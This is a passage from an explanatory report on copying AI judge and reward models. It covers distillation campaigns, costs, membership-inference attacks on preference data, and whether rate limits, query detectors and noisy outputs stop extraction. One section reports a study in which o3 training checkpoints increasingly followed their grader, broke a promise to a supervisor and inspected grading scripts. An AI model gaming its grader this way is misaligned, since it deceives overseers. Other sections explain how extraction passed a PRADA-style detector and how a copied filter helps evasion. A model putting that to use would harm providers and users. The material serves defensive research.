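| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | judging model outputs, scoring and filtering training data |
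| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | none |

Zhipu also gave another American company's model a series of hacking challenges and had Claude grade the answers. A developer can therefore use one provider's model to help decide which of another provider's outputs are worth learning from.

These companies allegedly used a general language model as a judge. None is accused of accessing the private reward models that Anthropic may use in its own training.

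### Using a judge live or training a copy

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response the model writes during training. If the model writes eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, the developer needs 160,000 scores. The developer can request every score from the judge while training runs. Anthropic's description of Claude functioning as a reward model fits this approach. Alternatively, the developer can collect a smaller set of scores, train a surrogate on them, and use it to score the rest.

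A live judge gives a better training signal than a copy. Training can exploit the judge's own flaws in either case, but with a copy it can also exploit copying errors, and the developer risks the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

A surrogate is also more dependable than a live judge. The provider of a live judge can see the traffic, close the accounts, or change the model halfway through a training run. None of this affects a surrogate the developer already has, and another run needs only computing time.

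A developer who saves the scores from live grading could use them to train a surrogate months later. Cutting off access ends the live grading but doesn't take back the scores already collected.

Filtering data, as Zhipu allegedly did, is simpler than either. The developer requests one score per example and trains on the highest-scoring ones. This needs no surrogate, and the developer benefits for as long as it has the filtered dataset.

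### What copied preferences cost

Human preferences are expensive to collect because someone has to read every response. Sun and colleagues describe language-model judges as a scalable alternative to costly human annotation, and the savings can be large. Among the openly distilled judges, GPT-4's judgments for JudgeLM cost about 4 cents each, and GPT-5's yes/no judgments for *How2Everything* cost about 0.2 cents each.

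If a person paid $20 an hour took two minutes to compare two chatbot answers, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $67,000 in wages. The same number of judgments would cost about $4,000 at JudgeLM's price of 4 cents each, and about $210 at *How2Everything*'s price of about 0.2 cents each, although its yes/no judgments are simpler. To match those prices, the person would have to finish each comparison in about seven seconds for JudgeLM and less than half a second for *How2Everything*, but reading and comparing two answers takes far longer.

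Training the copy can also be cheap. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical chat model Meditron-7B for about $12. They sent it 48,000 questions and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune an open LLaMA model on a single graphics processor.

The researchers' copy of Meditron gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron itself and 46% for the LLaMA model before training. They had trained the copy only on harmless exchanges, so it had no examples of refusals to learn from. Meditron isn't a scoring model, but a copied reward model could have a similar gap. If the copier never has the original score replies to harmful requests, the surrogate has to extrapolate how the original would score a refusal.

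The cheap labels also reflect the judge's preferences, which differ from people's. In *How2Everything*, for example, the copy of GPT-5's judgments agreed with GPT-5 more often than with human raters. A copier who could query a reward model trained on human choices would get better value, because the model's outputs draw on comparisons that the developer has already paid for.

### What a copy reveals about a hidden policy

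Companies can publish a content policy without revealing their classifier's exact boundary between allowed and prohibited text. Someone with a copy can look for that boundary by changing one feature of a text at a time and seeing how the score changes. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter used this method on their copy to look for what influenced its scores.

An investigator can use the same method to test for bias, such as whether a classifier scores a sentence differently depending on which group of people it mentions. Testing 1,000 sentences with 20 group names each takes 20,000 queries, or four days at OpenAI's free limit for its moderation service. Running the test on a copy requires no queries to the service, and the investigator can also use the copy's weights to see which words affected each score.

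Averaging over 1,000 sentences will cancel out most random copying errors, but systematic errors will remain. Some of these may come from the language model on which the surrogate is built, since Christian and colleagues found that the underlying language model can influence a reward model's values. An investigator who finds a bias in a copy should therefore send some of the same sentences to the original before attributing the bias to it.

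A copy of a judge with a hidden rubric can show, for example, that longer essays get higher marks, but not whether this comes from the rubric or from the underlying language model's own bias toward length.

### Can outsiders tell whose preferences were used?

Preference data can contain private material. A prompt may be a message that a real user wrote, and the choice between two responses records somebody's opinion. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. A successful attack could confirm that a developer had trained on a particular private conversation, though it wouldn't identify the person who made the choice.

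Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested such attacks on chat models after preference training. Their method uses the same ratios as the formula for recovering a reward. For a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, the attacker calculates

π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) − π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected),

where π and π_ref again stand for a response's probability after and before preference training. If training doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the result is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A high value suggests that the model trained on this pair.

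They compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, trains it on the scores of a separate reward model. The table gives the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

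| Chat model and data | What the attacker tests | Direct preference optimisation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange answers | chosen response | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange answers | rejected response | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange answers | whole pair | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | whole pair | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | whole pair | 0.77 | 0.55 |

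On Stack Exchange data, where the preferred answer was the one with more votes, direct preference optimisation badly exposed the training pairs, while PPO hardly exposed them. Feng and colleagues considered the two models similarly useful, so PPO gave more privacy with little loss of quality.

The attack was much weaker on film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one. Mistral learned to tell chosen from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of a pass through the data. The smaller GPT-2 was more vulnerable to the attack, and Feng and colleagues argue that a large model can learn such an easy rule without memorising individual examples.

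These figures are close to an upper limit, because the attacker could calculate exact probabilities and had the model from before preference training. The attack still worked when the researchers replaced that earlier model with one of a different size from the same family, scoring between 0.86 and 0.88 on Stack Exchange pairs. Closed commercial services usually withhold both the probabilities and the earlier model.

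A newer experiment on mathematics also suggests that training through a reward hides the underlying data. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares two ways of training the language model Qwen2-7B on the same data. After the model learned to imitate worked solutions, its loss on those solutions differed from its loss on unseen ones by 0.16 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms). After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, the difference was below 0.01 nats. The reward never used the worked solutions, so little in the training would make them more probable.

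### The reward model may remember more than the chat model

Feng and colleagues attacked the finished chat models, not the reward model that PPO relies on. The reward model is more likely to contain traces of the preference pairs because it trains on them directly. Its training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one, so it may separate any pairs it has memorised by a wider margin than equally clear pairs it has never seen. An attacker who could query it might exploit this by scoring both responses in a pair, though Feng and colleagues didn't test the idea.

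A copy would be a poor target for this attack. It learns from the original's outputs on the texts the copier sends, and those texts would include a private training pair only if the copier already had it. Without that pair, the copy might learn the general preference behind it, but nothing in its training would lead it to reproduce an unusually wide margin.

The copy could also help an attacker guess whether the original was trained on a particular pair of responses, by showing what margin to expect between their scores. If the copy scored the two almost equally while the original separated them sharply, the attacker would have some reason to suspect that the original had trained on the pair. Ordinary copying errors would produce many of the same discrepancies, so the attacker would need a very faithful copy or many related pairs.

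These results give developers worried about privacy a reason to train with a separate reward model and keep it private. Releasing only the chat model exposes the preference data much less if the model was trained with PPO than with direct preference optimisation. Selling access to the reward model could undo some of that protection.

### Evaluation and outside audits

Many people copy judges for ordinary reasons. Some want cheaper evaluation, as in *SAGE*, and others want a judge that the provider can't change. A fixed judge matters in research because a model might otherwise appear to improve between two tests only because the judge changed.

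Outsiders also have good reasons to check moderation systems, which can block legitimate speech or let abuse through. The Microsoft study *CorrectGuard* includes a small audit of this kind, in which Faulkner and colleagues measured the accuracy of three guardrails from other developers. They could download all three, so they didn't need to copy any.

An auditor who wants a similar error rate for a closed service can often send it the labelled texts directly. This gives the service's actual decisions, without copying errors. Copying is more useful when the auditor wants to run far more tests than the query budget allows, or to preserve a system that is about to change. For instance, researchers who used toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API won't be able to rerun their work on it once it closes, but a surrogate trained before then would let them do so approximately.

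Anyone who obtains an audit copy can use it to look for text that evades the filter, even if the auditor never intended that use. An auditor could reduce this risk by publishing the findings and keeping the weights private.

### Terms of service and the law

Anthropic said the campaigns it disclosed in February broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using distillation to build competitors, and that distillation is not itself illegal. Under such terms, a surrogate used to train a rival chatbot is a much clearer breach than one an auditor uses to study bias.

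In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. None of the companies responded to requests for comment.

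China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

The advisory is an accusation by security agencies, not a ruling by a court or regulator, and it concerns language models in general rather than scoring models. A commentary in Just Security, a website about law and national security, argues that the US government should respond in escalating phases, using legal powers it already has. A case about a scoring model could raise narrower questions, such as whether a list of scores deserves the same protection as the text a chatbot writes.

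### Models that adapt to their graders

AI models, like people and companies, might have a use for a copied grader. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever its grader scores highly, which may differ from what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to follow the grader when it conflicts with what developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

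They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, the documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding honesty |
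|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The two copies of each version differed only in their documents, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

The researchers found the same tendency in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, later versions sided with the grader more often on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

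To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also tested a version trained by others that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

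These results come mostly from coding, and from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The invented grader was an automated code checker rather than a reward model trained on preferences, although the researchers' definition of a grader includes both.

Some versions of o3 also looked for information about their graders without any such documents. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, they opened a grading script or ran searches aimed at the grader in up to a third of samples. A model with this tendency would presumably benefit from a faithful copy of its grader, because it could find out which answers score highly before submitting any, but the researchers did not test this.

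## Do rate limits and traffic monitoring stop extraction?

Rate limits slow extraction, but a limit low enough to stop it would also block ordinary customers, because a rough copy of a scoring model takes only a few hundred answers. Detectors that examine the text of queries have caught several kinds of attack in experiments, but they struggle when a copier sends text like everyone else's. Providers can also use what they know about the accounts behind the queries. Anthropic says its newest measures have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%, but that figure is for Claude's hidden reasoning, not reward model scores.

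### Why a cap stops customers first

If each account can make c queries a day, a copier with k accounts needs N / (k · c) days to collect N answers. At 100 queries a day per account, collecting 2,000 answers takes 20 days with one account and one day with 20 accounts.

Sun and colleagues class about 300 queries as a low budget for extraction and about 2,000 as a normal one. Honest customers often need far more:

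| Use of a judge | Queries | Days for one account at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction on a low budget | 300 | 3 |
| Extraction with JudgeStealer's stated budget | 600 | 6 |
| Extraction on a normal budget | 2,000 | 20 |
| Comparing two chatbots on 5,000 questions, about the size of JudgeLM's test set | 5,000 | 50 |
| Scoring three answers to each of 18,000 questions for a research project | 54,000 | 540 |
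| Scoring eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts in reinforcement learning | 160,000 | 1,600 |

The research project in the table is Sun and colleagues' own. They had GPT-5.4 judge a pool of that size before they began their experiments. The reinforcement-learning example is fairly modest, because Anthropic estimated in its February 2026 post that such training needs tens of thousands of unique tasks, and each task usually requires several scores.

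A provider would have to allow fewer than two queries a day to make collecting 600 scores take a year. At two a day, the customer comparing chatbots would wait almost seven years. Real limits are much higher. Even the free version of OpenAI's moderation service would accept 2,000 requests in eight minutes.

A moderate cap could even encourage copying. Suppose a developer needs 160,000 scores from a judge that allows 1,000 a day. Getting them all from the judge would take 160 days, but the developer could collect 600 scores on the first day and train a surrogate to produce the rest.

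Caps still have some value because they force a copier in a hurry to open more accounts. Each extra account gives the provider another chance to notice that the same copier is behind them.

### The size of the account networks

Anthropic's February totals of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts work out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, but usage varied widely. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges with hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. The other accounts must have averaged only about 560.

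A customer could easily make 670 requests in a week, so the number of requests would not have exposed a typical account. JudgeStealer used 600 scores, so someone could copy a judge with less traffic than one average account in these campaigns, and without a network of accounts.

The campaigns' total volume was also unremarkable. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that two of the companies could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The newsletter describes this as a small part of the synthetic data that customers generate through American companies' APIs. A provider that investigated every heavy user would therefore mostly investigate legitimate customers.

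### Three detectors built for other attacks

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of extraction in the queries themselves. PRADA, a detector from 2019, records each client's queries. According to Sun and colleagues, it measures how far each new query is from earlier ones that received the same label, then tests whether these distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Ordinary queries should roughly fit the curve. If a copier makes each query by slightly changing an earlier one, too many of the distances will be small, and PRADA will raise an alarm.

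SEAT (2021) uses a neural network trained to recognise similar queries and flags accounts that send many of them. This works against attacks that repeatedly alter a small set of images, as Papernot and colleagues did to copy digit classifiers. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) reports that SEAT fails when the queries are natural and unlike one another.

Those queries also copy a model best. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues copied a classifier of small photographs with 50,000 queries and access to its full probabilities. Copies trained on altered images, the type of attack SEAT was aimed at, agreed with the original on 41% to 44% of test images, while copies trained on public photographs agreed on 80% to 81%.

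Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' own detector, HODA, compares how hard the queries are. The provider saves several versions of its classifier during training and runs each query through all of them. A query is easy if even the early versions give it the final label, and hard if the label settles only near the end. For example, if five saved versions label a photograph "dog, cat, cat, cat, cat", the label has settled by the second version, so the photograph is fairly easy.

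HODA counts a client's queries at each level of difficulty and compares the counts with those from normal use. Attackers who lack images like the victim's training data send very few easy queries. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that HODA detected both kinds of attack with a high success rate after only 100 queries, and that it beat PRADA by a large margin.

That result depends on the copier having little or no suitable data. A judge normally scores ordinary answers to ordinary questions, and anyone can find such questions and generate answers to them, so a copier's queries needn't be unusually hard. HODA also requires versions of a classifier saved during its training, which a company doesn't have if its judge is a prompt running on a rented language model.

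### How JudgeStealer passed a PRADA-style check

Sun and colleagues tested JudgeStealer against a detector modelled on PRADA. The detector turned each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance to the nearest stored query. It then ran a standard statistical test on these distances, which produces a value, W, close to 1 when they fit a bell curve. The researchers used honest query sequences to set a threshold of 0.9223, and the detector flagged any user whose W fell below it.

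| Surrogate choosing the queries | W | Margin above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.9370 | 0.0147 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.9240 | 0.0017 |

Both sets of queries passed the detector. Sun and colleagues describe both values as clearly above the threshold, but the Qwen value is close enough that a threshold of 0.925 would have caught those queries. They don't report how many honest users the detector would flag at either setting, so the test doesn't show whether a stricter threshold would be practical.

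JudgeStealer wasn't specially designed to fool PRADA. Sun and colleagues think the distances between its queries resemble those of an honest user because it picks varied questions and leaves out isolated ones. These choices help it get more out of a limited number of queries, and they can also make the queries look more natural.

PRADA does poorly on text even without such an attack. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested the older detectors on text queries, keeping their original methods as far as possible. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

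### Comparing a whole window of traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector tests whether a window of 1,500 queries, taken as a group, differs from the provider's past honest traffic, rather than checking each query for suspicious content. The queries can come from one account or many.

The detector converts every query into an embedding and calculates a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

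average similarity within the past traffic + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If all three averages are 0.6, the result is zero and the two groups look alike. If the average similarity between the window's queries and past traffic is only 0.5, the result rises to 0.2. The provider compares batches of honest traffic with one another and sets the alarm threshold at the value that 95% of these comparisons stay below, so it doesn't need examples of attacks. The detector compares each new window with 20 honest batches and averages the results, which probably explains why false alarms were much rarer than 5%.

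Liu and colleagues tested fourteen combinations of attack and honest queries, including Krishna and colleagues' attack on BERT and Dai and colleagues' more efficient one. For this comparison, they adapted PRADA and SEAT to use the same windows and embeddings. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm.

| Share of the window sent by a copier | Liu and colleagues' detector | SEAT, adapted | PRADA, adapted |
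|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 97.9% | 66.3% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

An older statistical measure, Mahalanobis distance, caught 70.5% of attacks at the 5% level, more than this simple method did, but it also raised false alarms on 14.2% of honest windows.

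Even a 0.3% false-alarm rate creates work for a large service. A provider that handles 15 million queries a day would examine 10,000 windows and get about 30 false alarms each day. If the windows mix many customers, the provider also can't tell from an alarm which account is responsible.

Detecting an attack that makes up a small share of traffic requires large windows of queries. In tests on five of the combinations, when an attack made up 5% of traffic, the detector caught it 74.4% of the time with windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of the time with windows of 100. When the attack made up at least a quarter of traffic, the detector caught it nearly every time at all window sizes tested.

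If extraction queries made up 5% of traffic, 600 of them would be spread over eight windows. If the detector had an independent 59% chance of flagging each window, the copier would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing all eight. But 59% is an average, and Liu and colleagues found some attacks much harder to detect than others, especially those with queries similar to honest ones. A copier using such queries could pass many windows in a row.

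### What the detector assumes

The past traffic has to be honest. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into it and measured the effect:

| Attack queries in the "honest" traffic | False alarms | Attacks caught at 5% of a window | Attacks caught at 10% of a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

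If 5% of the reference traffic consists of attack queries, the detector treats a window with 5% attack queries as normal and a clean window as suspicious. A provider that starts monitoring after copiers have become regular users could end up with a contaminated reference like this. Honest traffic also changes, so the provider has to keep updating the reference without letting attack queries into it.

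Liu and colleagues also tried two attacks that chose queries to resemble honest traffic. Detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70% for one attack and 78% for the other, but the surrogate's agreement with the victim, a classifier of film reviews, also fell, from 78.3% to about 70–71%. Both attacks still triggered an alarm every time they made up 10% or more of a window. Liu and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might be harder to detect without losing as much fidelity.

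The windows of honest traffic came from the same datasets as the reference traffic, so the false-alarm rate is probably too low for individual customers. A hospital testing a medical chatbot would send a judge almost only medical questions, and its window could look as unusual as an attack when compared with the provider's overall traffic. A provider could instead compare each customer's traffic with that customer's own history, but new customers don't have one.

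The tests also required an easier distinction than a judge's provider would have to make. Many of the attack queries came from Wikipedia, while the honest ones were film reviews, news stories or other inputs for the victim's task. JudgeStealer sends everyday questions with answers from well-known models, much as a company comparing chatbots would. Sun and colleagues don't report testing JudgeStealer against this detector.

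### A theoretical limit on watching queries

A better detector of this kind might still fail. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer asks whether monitoring queries can ever provide a mathematical guarantee against extraction. He calls a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and stops them from reconstructing the model.

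A defence that accepts only clients whose queries look ordinary would prevent copying if the model were also too hard to learn from ordinary examples. This argument fails if a copier can send queries that look ordinary but reveal more than ordinary queries do.

Karchmer proves that such queries exist under four conditions:

- the defence relies on the distribution of a client's queries and runs in a reasonable amount of time;
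- it meets a basic form of completeness, so it doesn't shut out honest clients;
- a reasonably small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input, can do the same job as the model;
- a cryptographic problem called learning parity with noise is very hard.

In that problem, the goal is to find a secret string of zeros and ones from clues such as "the first, fourth and ninth digits add up to an even number". If every clue is true, you can find the string with school algebra. If some of the clues, chosen at random, are false, no fast method is known, and cryptographers have built codes on the assumption that none exists.

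The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which aimed partly to let scientists outsource experiments without revealing what they were trying to find out. The copier uses the hard problem to disguise informative queries as random ones. Only the copier has the secret needed to use the answers, and a defence that could tell the queries from random ones would have solved the hard problem. The copier can choose all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the defence works.

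The theorem rules out a detector that is guaranteed to protect every model, including simple ones. It doesn't prove that anyone can covertly copy a commercial reward model, because a large neural network may not be equivalent to any small decision tree, and a copier can't set the features of a text as freely as the digits in a string. Karchmer extended the method to some other kinds of input, but only for models that depend on very few features.

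It also leaves out several defences. A provider can change its answers, which the next section covers, or refuse to serve people it can't identify. Liu and colleagues note that a real provider can also use timestamps, account details and rate limits, none of which are part of their detector.

### Linking accounts and checking identities

Anthropic relied heavily on such information in February. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies also helped Anthropic attribute the three campaigns. The company has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts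 used most often.

Sharing indicators matters because the same companies may use several providers, so an indicator found by one provider could help the others. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the American agencies' September advisory describes account misuse and proxy networks in campaigns against models from several American companies.

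Monitoring may not detect extraction in time to stop it. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign involved over 13 million exchanges.

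Some of these signals would be less useful against someone copying a judge. Anthropic lists highly repetitive prompts as a hallmark of distillation, but anyone who uses a judge for evaluation also sends the same rubric over and over. Coordination between accounts is a good clue only if the copier uses several, and one account is enough to collect 600 scores.

Identity checks don't depend on the size of the attack. A company that sells a reward model to a few dozen verified customers knows who could have copied it, and can ban copying in their contracts. Those customers could still break the ban, but they would have more to lose than someone with a disposable account. A free moderation service with many thousands of users would find such checks much harder to impose.

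### What the 90% to 99% reduction measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, makes the most striking claim for a provider's defences. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods reduced the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. This data is the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now 10 to 100 times lower.

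Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a fall in suspected extraction. The total may omit data collected by any distillers who have found a method Anthropic doesn't detect.

Anthropic concentrated on reasoning because distillers value it highly. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on its full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The article doesn't give the model's score before this training, so we can't tell how much the summaries contributed.

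According to 许, Anthropic defends the reasoning by restricting access to it, using classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and making repeated attempts more expensive. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

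According to an Anthropic help page, Claude's reasoning is encrypted, and on several recent models only the account that created it, or a linked account, can have Claude read it again. This restriction makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects ordinary customers, whose private information might otherwise leak through a shared transcript.

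Most of these measures do nothing to protect a score, because a judge has to show its score to the customer:

| Measure | Protects hidden reasoning | Protects scores |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting reasoning and tying it to an account | yes | no |
| Blocking attempts to extract reasoning | yes | no |
| Tighter limits after repeated attempts | yes | only if the copier also seeks reasoning |
| Finding and banning linked accounts | yes | yes, if the ban comes early enough |
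| Checking customers' identities | yes | yes, by deterring some copiers |

Hiding a judge's reasoning might still make it somewhat harder to copy, since JudgeStealer's surrogates improved when they were trained on that reasoning. But the attack also worked with scores alone, and customers can often ask for a short explanation in the judge's visible answer.

Ban speed matters more when an attacker is collecting reward model scores, because a copier may need relatively few of them. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. A ban that fast could protect most of the data in a campaign of millions of exchanges, but a copier who needs 600 scores could collect them in two hours at five a minute.

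Anthropic's measures have required some developers to update their software, and its classifiers occasionally block legitimate requests, which customers still pay for. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic would have amounted to trillions of tokens. It wants other providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. Someone who just wants a cheap judge could also switch models, but someone planning to evade a particular moderation classifier has to copy that classifier.

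## Do coarser, noisier or watermarked answers stop extraction?

Altering a scoring model's answers can make copying slower or less exact, but nobody appears to have shown that it prevents a useful copy while leaving the answers worth paying for. The most promising results come from image classifiers with 100 or more categories, whose outputs are quite unlike a reward model's single score. In tests on judge models, a defence meant to make the answers less useful as training data lowered the copies' accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and a watermark left no detectable trace in the copies.

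### Why noise hurts customers more than copiers

Customers pay for a score because it tells them how good or harmful a text is, and a copier trains on the same information. Unless a detector can distinguish copiers from customers, a provider can't withhold that information from copiers without also withholding it from customers. A second scoring model that outsiders never query avoids this conflict, because no customer needs its scores.

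Suppose a provider adds random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every score. The reward model has a public, frozen backbone, so its score is a weighted sum of d features that the copier can calculate. The copier collects n noisy scores and finds the weights that fit them best.

The n errors can vary in n independent ways, but a model with d weights can follow them in only d of those ways. The fit therefore absorbs a share d/n of the noise and averages out the rest, which leaves the copy with a mean squared error of about

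σ²d/n.

With σ = 0.5, d = 4,096 and n = 40,960, the copy's mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The scores the provider sold each had a mean squared error of 0.25, so the copy is more accurate than the scores it was trained on. Its typical error is about 0.16 points, compared with 0.5 for the provider's scores. On texts outside the copier's collection, the copy's mean squared error would be slightly higher, at about 0.028. NVIDIA's former allowance of 100,000 free calls would have reduced the mean squared error to about 0.01.

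When a customer compares two responses, each score contains a random error. If one response should score one point higher than the other, noise with σ = 0.5 reverses their order about 8% of the time, while the copy would almost never reverse it. To hold the copy's mean squared error at 0.25, the provider would have to raise σ to about 1.58, and customers would see the wrong order about a third of the time.

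Noise would most affect customers who rely on individual scores, such as a platform that uses one score to decide whether to allow or block each message. Someone who averages thousands of scores to compare two chatbots would hardly notice it, because the noise mostly averages out, as it does for the copier.

Real copies also have errors from using the wrong features or too small a model. Noise adds to these errors, but its contribution shrinks as the copier collects more answers. If a score depended almost entirely on 100 known combinations of features, 600 noisy scores would be enough to reduce the noise's contribution to about 0.04. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses the same trade-off between protection and usefulness for several learning methods, including polynomial regression and neural networks.

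### Fresh noise and fixed noise

If the provider draws new noise for every query, a copier can send the same text repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging m answers divides the variance of the noise by m, so 25 repetitions reduce a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.1. This helps anyone who needs the true score of a particular text, such as an attacker checking whether an edit has lowered the text's harm score.

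The provider can stop this by computing the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same altered score and repeating a query reveals nothing new. The provider must also handle trivial edits, since adding a comma would otherwise produce fresh noise.

Fixed noise doesn't protect the linear model, because the calculation above doesn't rely on repeating queries. When noise is drawn afresh for each query, a copier who uses n queries on n/m different texts, repeating each m times, cuts the noise variance per text to σ²/m but has fewer texts to fit. The result is (σ²/m) · d / (n/m) = σ²d/n, the same as without repetition. A copier with enough different texts therefore loses nothing when fixed noise makes repetition useless.

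The errors would survive this averaging only if they followed a pattern that the copy learns along with the real scores. Customers would then get the same systematic errors. If a platform blocks messages based on the distorted scores, an attacker trying to get past it needs a copy of exactly those scores.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

Rounding scores to whole numbers also adds a small error. When the scores are spread over several points, the error's variance is about 1/12, or 0.083, a third of the variance of noise with σ = 0.5. If the rounding errors behaved like random noise, the linear copy trained on 40,960 rounded scores would have a mean squared error of only 0.008.

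Whole-number scores didn't stop JudgeStealer from making rough copies of judges. Rounding further, to three grades for example, would reduce the information in each answer, but customers could no longer distinguish most pairs of decent responses.

Returning only a label removes more information. Krishna and colleagues found that this hardly affected a copy's agreement with the original, while He and colleagues found that it made evasion harder. These results are compatible because a copy trained on labels can learn which side of the boundary ordinary texts fall on without learning exactly how close they are to it. An attacker attempting evasion needs those distances to find the smallest change that crosses the boundary.

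### Prediction poisoning and how copiers undo it

Most research on altered answers concerns image classifiers that return a probability for every category. It is useful as history because it includes several defences that looked strong until the copier learned about them.

Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper, is designed to disrupt the copy's training. An attacker trains a copy by adjusting its weights in the direction that brings its probabilities closer to the victim model's. The defence alters the victim's probabilities, within a set limit, so that this direction is as far as possible from the one the original probabilities would give. The provider can also require the most likely category to stay the same, so that customers who use only the label are unaffected.

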